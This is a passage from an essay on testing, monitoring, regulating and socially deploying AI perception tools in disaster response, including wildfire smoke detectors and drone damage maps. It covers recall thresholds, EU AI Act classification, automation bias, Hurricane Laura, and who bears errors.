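| Monitoring | An automatic landmark check every ten minutes, and a monthly comparison with dispatch records. |
| Withdrawal | On clear days, five misses in a block of 20 fires; in any condition, an untested change to the camera or software. |

The recall figures need to be based on enough test fires. If the software's true recall is r, its chance of finding all n independent test fires is rⁿ. The county can set n so that software with recall below the minimum would have at most a 5% chance of finding them all and passing.

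| Condition | Minimum recall | Fires needed if the software misses none | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 29 | Emergency calls |
| Clear night | 80% | 14 | Thermal satellites and emergency calls |
| Haze or old smoke, landmark visible | 70% | 9 | Patrol flight |
| Landmark hidden | No claim | – | Lookouts and ground patrols |

If the software misses one fire on a clear day, the county needs 46 test fires instead of 29. Few counties have that many in a season, so neighbouring counties could pool their footage. A lower minimum is acceptable in haze because the software only supplements the patrol in those conditions, but dispatchers need to know the lower figure.

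The landmark check follows a principle in AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues require monitoring of the assumptions behind a safety case. In their example, a car with a pedestrian detector meant for daylight measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Likewise, the county's software would mark a camera as "not watching" whenever it lost the landmark.

The withdrawal rule is a compromise between withdrawing sound software and missing a decline in recall. If true recall were 90%, the software would miss five or more of 20 fires by chance about 4% of the time. If recall had fallen to 70%, a single block of 20 fires would trigger withdrawal about three times in four, and at 50% it would almost always do so. Because 20 fires may take months to accumulate, an untested change triggers withdrawal immediately. The county should also name the person who can switch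 the alerts off and decide what evidence would justify switching them back on, such as a repeat of the original test.

### What exercises, shadow use and reviews can show

An exercise tests whether people and equipment work together. The county can blind a camera, cut the network or feed in yesterday's images, and see whether anyone notices and starts the fallback. A planned burn provides real smoke at a known time. But crews light planned burns in mild weather, so a good result is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a windy day in August. The CURSE exercise in Florida had the same limitation, since it tested the workflow thoroughly but there was no hurricane damage to find.

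In shadow use, the software runs on live images while dispatchers work as before and don't see its alerts. This measures the false alarm rate in local weather without putting anyone at risk. It can also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose human watchers find 40 fires and the software finds 36, including 30 that the watchers also found. The software's estimated recall is 30/40, or 75%. If the watchers and the software miss fires independently, the total number of fires is about 40 × 36/30 = 48, so both missed two. But haze tends to hide the same fires from people and software, so the real total is probably higher and the recall lower. Shadow use also can't show how dispatchers will behave once they rely on the alerts.

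A review after each event can use emergency calls, crew reports and burn scars to identify fires that both the watchers and the software missed. It is the best source for estimating the share of fires outside the cameras' view. The results come too late to help during the event, and small fires that go out unnoticed never enter the records. An agency needs reviews from several seasons to get useful figures for rare conditions.

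### Buying a system

An agency that buys a system can reuse part of the vendor's safety case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a series of cases in which a supplier makes claims about a component, a manufacturer about the intended use of the whole product, and an operator about its own specific use. The manufacturer and operator can each build on the previous case if its assumptions hold. If a vendor assumes that a person reviews every alert within two minutes, a county with no night shift can't rely on the vendor's case at night.

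The county should therefore ask for the assumptions as well as the scores, and run its own acceptance test before signing. The test should use images from the county's own cameras that the vendor has never seen, keep the alert threshold fixed, and require a pass in every condition instead of a good average. The contract should give the county the system's logs and the right to stop using the system. It should also require the vendor to announce each model update, so the county can repeat the test before switching.

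### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch first responders, prioritize dispatches, or triage emergency patients. The annex doesn't list flood mapping, damage mapping or smoke detection, so their status depends on the system's intended purpose. The table applies the Act's wording to some of the uses described earlier.

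| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls or dispatching crews | High-risk, point 5(d) |
| Triage of emergency patients | High-risk, point 5(d) |
| Deciding a household's public aid from a damage label | High-risk if for a public authority, point 5(a) |
| Safety component in running water supply, electricity or road traffic | High-risk, point 2 |
| Smoke alerts to a dispatcher | Unclear; depends on how far the alert determines the dispatch |
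| General flood map for planning | Probably not high-risk |
| Diagnosis from chest X-rays | High-risk under Annex I if medical device law requires an outside assessment |

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a person make the final decision doesn't change a system's classification. If several programs together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system, so a smoke detector that feeds a program for ranking calls would probably be high-risk along with it. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission calls for a narrow reading of this exemption. The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

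Article 10 requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the place where people will use the system, so a flood model for the Alps needs more than data from river plains. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to faults in the system and its surroundings. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

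Under the EU AI Act, agencies that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The Act sets no minimum recall for smoke or darkness, so each agency must set its own. Technical standards may eventually help, because providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

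These high-risk duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The obligations themselves did not change. Agencies and providers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. Article 46 of the Act allows civil protection authorities facing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life to put a high-risk system into service before getting authorisation. They must request authorisation without undue delay, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results.

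In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers federal agencies such as FEMA. It requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes uses with a significant effect on safety. Agencies must stop using a system that doesn't meet these conditions, unless they have a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind state or county agencies, which run most emergency responses, so they need to check their state's law and put comparable conditions in their contracts. Software that diagnoses patients from medical images is subject to the FDA's rules for medical devices.

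### Objections to safety cases

Critics of safety cases, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn of confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. An example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

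Independent testing can partly establish that a system is fit for use. In the wildfire case, the developers' labelled test produced no false alarms, but an outside team found failures in urban areas. An agency could go further and ask a second team to write the case against using the system, though this wouldn't help if the agency had already decided to buy it.

Small agencies, such as county fire departments, can't afford to prepare an AMLAS safety case for every tool. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to an automatic braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. The method requires 34 pieces of documented evidence, and the safety case was large even though the operating conditions were minimal.

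The amount of assurance work can depend on how dangerous an error would be. York's researchers used a lighter version of AMLAS for their burnt-area maps because errors in the maps posed no direct threat to life. They saved work by letting the same team prepare the training and verification data, and the problem with thick smoke and cloud appeared only in later testing. For tools that affect dispatch, agencies could share the work of building the full safety case and each write only the local part.

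An agency also cannot list every condition in advance. Mathematical proofs can cover untested inputs, but usually only small changes to a given input. According to the AMLAS guidance, proving that a network tolerates tiny changes in pixel values reveals little about how it copes with rain. In *veriFIRE*, Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) worked on a more practical property, that an airborne detector should still recognise a wildfire as it becomes more intense. That is only one property, and the work was still in progress.

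The most practical reply is to treat every unlisted condition as untested and use the fallback when one occurs. This works only if someone notices that conditions have changed. The landmark check would catch fog, but it might miss a new kind of camera fault that leaves the landmark sharp and blurs the valley behind it, and the county would probably discover that fault when the system missed a fire.

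## What does social robustness require?

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that AI should be both technically and socially robust, since a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. A smoke detector that works in haze is technically robust, but it doesn't help much if the dispatcher has learned to ignore its alerts.

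Lee, Comes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap Toward Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience and Management*, list the group's seven requirements. One is technical robustness and safety. Most of the others, such as human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability, depend heavily on the people who run a system and live with its results. In disaster response, social robustness means the ability of the people, organisations and communities around a system to use it, catch its errors and bear its failures. An agency can test for it with four questions:

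1. Can the users understand the output?
2. Can they catch and correct errors?
3. Do errors fall more heavily on some people than on others?
4. Does the response still work when the system fails?

### Output that busy people can read

During Hurricane Debby, the developers of Florida's damage model assumed that emergency managers would prefer files for mapping software. The operations centre had only one specialist who could use them, and Manzini and colleagues report that this person was soon overloaded. On the managers' advice, the developers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which any computer can open.

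A spreadsheet makes some errors harder to see, though. On a map, a responder may notice that an outline lies beside a house instead of on it, but a row with an address and the word "destroyed" doesn't show this. A small picture next to each address would let the reader check the label without mapping software.

In *Legal and ethical considerations for demand-driven data collection and AI-based analysis*, Gilga, Hochwarter and colleagues (2025) used five workshops and three surveys to ask 104 experts from German and Austrian relief organisations what they needed from flood data. The experts wanted data within three hours of requesting it. They cared most about speed early in a flood and about accuracy later. They also wanted the display to show the source and time of each item and to warn them at once when a source stopped delivering. Florida's drone images took about a day to reach the model,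 roughly eight times the three-hour limit.

These answers describe what people want, which is easier to find out than whether they understand the output they get. An agency can test understanding by giving managers a sample output and a few minutes to answer four questions: where to send the first crew, when the picture was taken, which areas nobody has seen, and how often such labels are wrong. If ten managers take the test and all answer correctly, probably at least 74% of similar managers would too.

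### Relying on a tool too much or too little

Users who understand an output may still not check it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Both groups could see the gauges, but when the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

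Suppose the same rates applied to a damage model that finds 80% of damaged houses. A reviewer who accepted all its correct findings and caught 59% of its misses would find about 92% of them, less than a person working alone. Nobody working alone can look through hundreds of gigabytes of drone images in a day, so in that respect the comparison is unfair to the model. Still, it suggests that a reviewer corrects fewer of a model's omissions than one would expect. A responder who checked only the roads that a model marked as damaged would likewise miss any blocked road that it marked as clear.

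The opposite problem is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because too many alarms have been false. The evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that deaths were 12% to 29% higher when an area's share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took shelter, and that residents didn't know how often their local warnings were wrong.

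Deaths are a more convincing measure than survey answers, although areas with many false warnings may differ in other ways that affect deaths. Both studies concern the public. Fatigue seems more likely among dispatchers, who review smoke alerts all day and learn exactly how many are false, than among residents who hear a few sirens a year.

Trust based on experience takes time to build. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes Australian fire teams who came to trust a detection system over several seasons by comparing its output with what they found on the ground. Cloud and smoke reduced its accuracy, and crews had to check false alarms in the field. Utkar also warns that users who don't know a model's limits may rely on it too much or ignore it. He is a content writer at Omdena, the organisation behind projects in his article, and gives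 no figures, so the article is best read as a supplier's account of its experience.

User satisfaction is weak evidence that users can spot a model's errors. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the Florida exercise were satisfied with the model's output, although its road labels were mostly unusable. The paper doesn't state how many people were asked or whether they had seen the road labels. A better test would be to plant ten known errors in an exercise map, including damaged houses labelled intact, and count how many the users find.

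### Hurricane Laura and the demolished homes

Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana on 27 August 2020 with winds of more than 150 miles per hour and destroyed an estimated 10,000 homes there, according to the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024). Because of COVID-19, agencies wanted to assess damage without sending people into homes. FEMA's *New Process* (2020) announced remote inspections for Louisiana applicants and called them "comparable to traditional, in-person inspections". The US Army Corps of Engineers used drones to help decide which homes qualified for temporary roofs, according to a photo caption in DVIDS's *Blue Roof recipients witness USACE innovation* (2020).

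In Lake Charles, agencies treated drone images as an adequate substitute for ground inspections. Manzini and colleagues, citing the National Academies study, report that people mislabelled the damage in these images, which led to the demolition of repairable houses. Owners and agencies both bore heavy costs, and the agencies then refused to use virtual inspections in future disasters. Manzini and colleagues don't say how many houses were lost.

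The case is evidence of what happens when an organisation lets a label from an image settle an irreversible decision. It isn't evidence about any model's accuracy, because people made these labels. A perception model trained on similar labels would repeat the mistakes faster and over a larger area.

The account also doesn't include how a wrong label led to a demolition, but Louisiana's rules suggest one way this could have happened. FEMA told homeowners after Laura that if their community found a house "substantially damaged", they might have to elevate, relocate or demolish it. In the US, a building usually counts as substantially damaged if repairs would cost at least half its value before the damage, though some communities set a stricter threshold.

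With a threshold like this, a modest error can determine whether a house survives. A house that was worth $100,000 and needs $40,000 of repairs is below the threshold. If someone reading a drone image overestimates the cost by a quarter, it reaches $50,000 and the house is classified as substantially damaged. Cheaper houses also reach the threshold with less damage. A $30,000 roof is 15% of the value of a $200,000 house and 50% of the value of a $60,000 one, so the same label puts the owner of the cheaper house at much greater risk.

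Owners could appeal, which ought to catch some errors. But restoring electricity took five to six weeks, and local officials told the National Academies that the main broadband provider had "failed miserably". People without a connection struggled to find out what help existed. An appeal can't save a house if the owner learns of the decision too late, so an agency that relies on appeals should first make sure the owner knows about the decision.

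The agencies understandably gave up virtual inspections, but they also lost a quick way to choose which houses to visit first. A narrower rule would have kept that benefit by letting them use images to decide where to send inspectors, while allowing demolitions only on the basis of an inspector's visit.

### Who bears the errors

A good average can hide a group for whom a system works badly, as with the pulse oximeters that misread darker skin. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested six image-recognition systems on photographs of household items, such as soap and spices, from many countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with an income below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. Because the photographs showed household items, the size of the gap doesn't carry over to damage maps.

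Damage maps probably have some gap too. In informal settlements, small houses often touch, and a building dataset may merge several into one outline, as Microsoft's did in some Turkish cities. A patched metal roof can look damaged even when the storm did not harm it. If the training images came mostly from detached houses in rich countries, they include few roofs of this kind.

In the earlier example, a town has 10,000 buildings, of which 500 are damaged, and a model finds 80% of the damaged ones. Suppose 100 of the damaged buildings are in an informal settlement, where recall is 40%, and the other 400 are elsewhere, where it is 90%. The model then misses 60 damaged buildings in the settlement and 40 in the rest of the town. An agency that measured only the overall recall of 80% wouldn't notice this disparity.

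Checking for a gap of this size takes little work. If inspectors identify 30 damaged buildings in each area, and the model found 12 of the 30 in the settlement and 27 of the 30 in the other area, the 95% intervals for its detection rates are roughly 25% to 58% and 74% to 97%, which don't overlap. The inspectors must find the buildings independently of the map, since a sample drawn from flagged buildings would contain none that the model missed.

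Missing data can have the same effect as low recall. Utkar reports that in several crisis forecasting projects, the areas with the weakest data were also among the most vulnerable, and the models sometimes underestimated their risk. Analysts therefore marked these areas for closer review. A damage map needs to mark districts that drones didn't reach in the same way, because otherwise their residents compete for aid with neighbours whose damage is on record.

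Past aid decisions are a risky source of training labels. The National Academies cite research in which 13% of Black and 28% of Hispanic applicants were approved for recovery assistance, compared with 45% of White applicants. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from unequal damage, insurance or treatment. But if a developer used approved applications as a record of which houses were damaged, the model would also learn patterns in who was approved.

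Social robustness requires more than equal recall. Lee and colleagues distinguish fairness, where a system's results don't depend on attributes such as race or income, from equity, which means reducing the disproportionate harm that crises do to vulnerable people. For example, a family without insurance may need help sooner than an insured family with the same damage. Drawing on a literature review and 2021 focus groups with 13 experienced practitioners, they argue that current models maximise efficiency for the organisations that use them because nobody has yet turned equity into something a model can calculate.

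Aid groups can account for need by combining the damage map with other data. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the charity GiveDirectly used a Google model to find Florida communities with high levels of both storm damage and poverty, and offered residents $700 each through an app for managing food stamps. This method couldn't reach poor people who didn't use the app. Because GiveDirectly used the model to choose communities, one mislabeled house mattered less than it did after Typhoon Sinlaku, when the Red Cross used damage assessments of individual homes to decide on grants.

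### Working without the system

Gilga and colleagues warn that responders who rely on AI analysis could lose the ability to work without it. They expect this to become a problem only as such tools become common, and they didn't measure it. A major storm can make these tools unavailable. Hurricane Laura cut power for weeks and brought down radio towers, so a response plan that needed a data connection for every decision would have stopped when the towers fell.

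A system can also fail because people lose confidence in it. Manzini and colleagues describe the risk that managers reject a model's output partway through a response, after planning to rely on it. Staff would then have to leave other tasks to read the images themselves. At 30 seconds per building, a team of four would need nearly 21 hours for 10,000 buildings. An agency with no such team on call could not carry out this fallback.

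At Dekle Beach, Florida's managers were better protected than this. When the researchers withheld the model's labels, the managers still had the drone map, and the model had only been an addition to their normal way of working. An agency can find out whether it is in the same position by switching the model off without notice halfway through an exercise and measuring how long the team takes to send out its next crews.

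A warning system's failure may not be obvious. An opinion article in Eos (2024), an earth science magazine, discusses Google's earthquake alert system, which detects shaking with the motion sensors in Android phones. When earthquakes struck Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, people reported receiving few alerts, and outsiders could not tell whether the problem was in detecting the earthquakes or sending the warnings. In 2025, Google told the BBC that the system had sent only 469 of its most urgent alerts for the first earthquake, although about ten million people had been close enough to receive one.

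Google's later figures are useful, but they came more than two years after the earthquakes, and until then authorities in other countries couldn't know how far to rely on the alerts. The *Eos* article recommends regular independent audits and public reports. If a government doesn't own the system, the agency could ask the owner to promise to publish such figures within weeks of any event for which the system should have given a warning.

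### Addresses, consent and liability

Street addresses made Florida's results easier to use but also more sensitive. A list of addresses with damage labels identifies households and shows which homes are probably empty, even though the images are too coarse to recognise faces. At 1.65 centimetres per pixel, a face seen from above covers only about ten pixels. Gilga and colleagues warn that criminals could similarly use social media data to find damaged shops. They recommend logging who used the system and when, and setting rules on sharing its results. For damage maps, the agency could publish totals by district and give the address list only to crews and caseworkers.

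People whose homes a drone photographs after a flood can't realistically give consent first. Social media users haven't clearly consented either, according to Gilga and colleagues, because they may have accepted a platform's terms without reading them. Using these images and posts therefore requires another basis under European data protection law, which still applies in a disaster. Public bodies will usually rely on a legal duty or a task in the public interest, either of which must have a basis in European or national law.

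Gilga and colleagues found that the German state of Hesse has only a general clause, which allows data processing with a limited effect on people's rights. They call for more specific rules because disaster managers are rarely lawyers and can't work out during a flood what the clause permits. Their analysis concerns public social media posts. Drone images may raise different issues, but the law's basic principles apply to both. An agency should collect only the data the response needs, use it only for that purpose and delete it afterwards, and it can write these limits down before the next flood.

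Errors can also create legal liability. In their paper on the CURSE exercise, Manzini and colleagues warn that using the damage model without human oversight may be negligent misrepresentation, which broadly means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on and lose by. They reason that managers form expectations about the model's accuracy that the developers have neither corrected nor restricted. Manzini and colleagues are engineers citing a law textbook, and they name no case in which a court has applied negligent misrepresentation to a damage map.

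They also say that drone pilots and data managers are responsible for the quality of what they deliver. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of the work. The pilots, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact. The data manager doesn't know how the drone was flown, and the results go to a shared folder where almost anyone in the response can use them for any purpose. A pilot can take responsibility for sharp, complete images taken in good light, but not for a label that someone else's model adds later.

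Dividing the duties by what each person can check would be fairer. The pilot would sign for the images, and the data manager would sign for the alignment and the labels. The manager who makes a decision would sign for using the map only for its stated purpose. Printing that purpose on every page, such as "for choosing where to send inspectors", would also correct the false expectations that Manzini and colleagues worry about.

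### When a flawed map is better than none

Emergency managers reasonably object that all this checking takes time, and that delay harms people too. Hurricane Delta reached Louisiana six weeks after Laura, and its wind and rain further damaged buildings that Laura had weakened. A family still waiting for a temporary roof could lose much of what the first storm had spared. Such losses help explain why some managers would accept a rough answer if it came within a day.

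The town with 500 damaged buildings shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose crews can inspect 500 buildings a day. Without a map, they need 20 days to visit all 10,000, and the owner of a damaged building waits 10 days on average. The flawed model flags 1,350 buildings, 950 of them wrongly. If crews visit the flagged buildings first and then the rest, the average wait falls to about 3.4 days, even though most of their early visits are to intact buildings.

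A perfect map would do better than a flawed one only if it arrived within about three days, assuming crews inspected buildings at random until then. An agency that held back a flawed map for a week to improve it would therefore make most people wait longer.

The result depends on the crews inspecting the unflagged buildings after the flagged ones. The owners of the 100 damaged buildings that the model missed wait about 11 days, slightly longer than the 10 days without a map. If the agency stops after the flagged buildings, crews never inspect theirs. The benefit is also unequal. With the recall figures from the earlier example, the average wait falls to about 7 days in the informal settlement and 2 days elsewhere. If inspections stop early, 60% of the settlement's damaged buildings are left out, compared with 10% in the rest of the town.

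A cash programme in Togo suggests that imperfect tools can still be worth using. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used satellite images to find the poorest areas and phone records to choose recipients there. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) estimated that this approach wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. It would have wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more than methods based on a complete social registry, but Togo had none.

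The model should therefore be compared with what the agency would do without it. A rough map can be a large improvement in a place with no registry, no inspectors and no recent survey, but it may add little in a small town where the fire chief knows every street. Lee and colleagues similarly write that low-tech methods can work better where data is unreliable.

Responders can accept many errors in exchange for speed when the errors are easy to correct. If an agency uses drone images to decide which houses get temporary roofs, a wrong approval wastes some plastic sheeting, and a visit can correct a wrong refusal, provided the owner can request one. Demolition can't be undone, and it can usually wait a few days for an inspector.

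### Sound models and sound organisations

A sound model can fail because nobody maintains it. Utkar writes that after the first deployment, it often becomes unclear who updates the data, retrains the model and fits it into daily work, and that tools without an owner can end up as unused prototypes. Agencies may also reject an accurate model. Those in Lake Charles probably would not have used one to assess damage, because they had already decided against virtual inspections.

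Authorities can lose public trust in the same way. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that people trust authorities less when they think they have been treated unfairly. If residents see that aid guided by a map reaches one side of the river and misses the other, they may refuse to cooperate with the next survey, even if the developers have since corrected the model.

A mediocre model can be useful in a well-run organisation. The Australian fire teams' detector could make errors because of cloud and smoke, but the teams sent someone to look before acting on a detection, and they learned when the detector tended to be wrong. In California's camera network, a person also checks every smoke alert. In both cases a false alarm wastes a little time, and the people whose time it wastes can correct the error.

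Good organisation helps much less with silent failures, because a well-trained team flying a detector that can't see at dusk gets no more detections than a careless team would.
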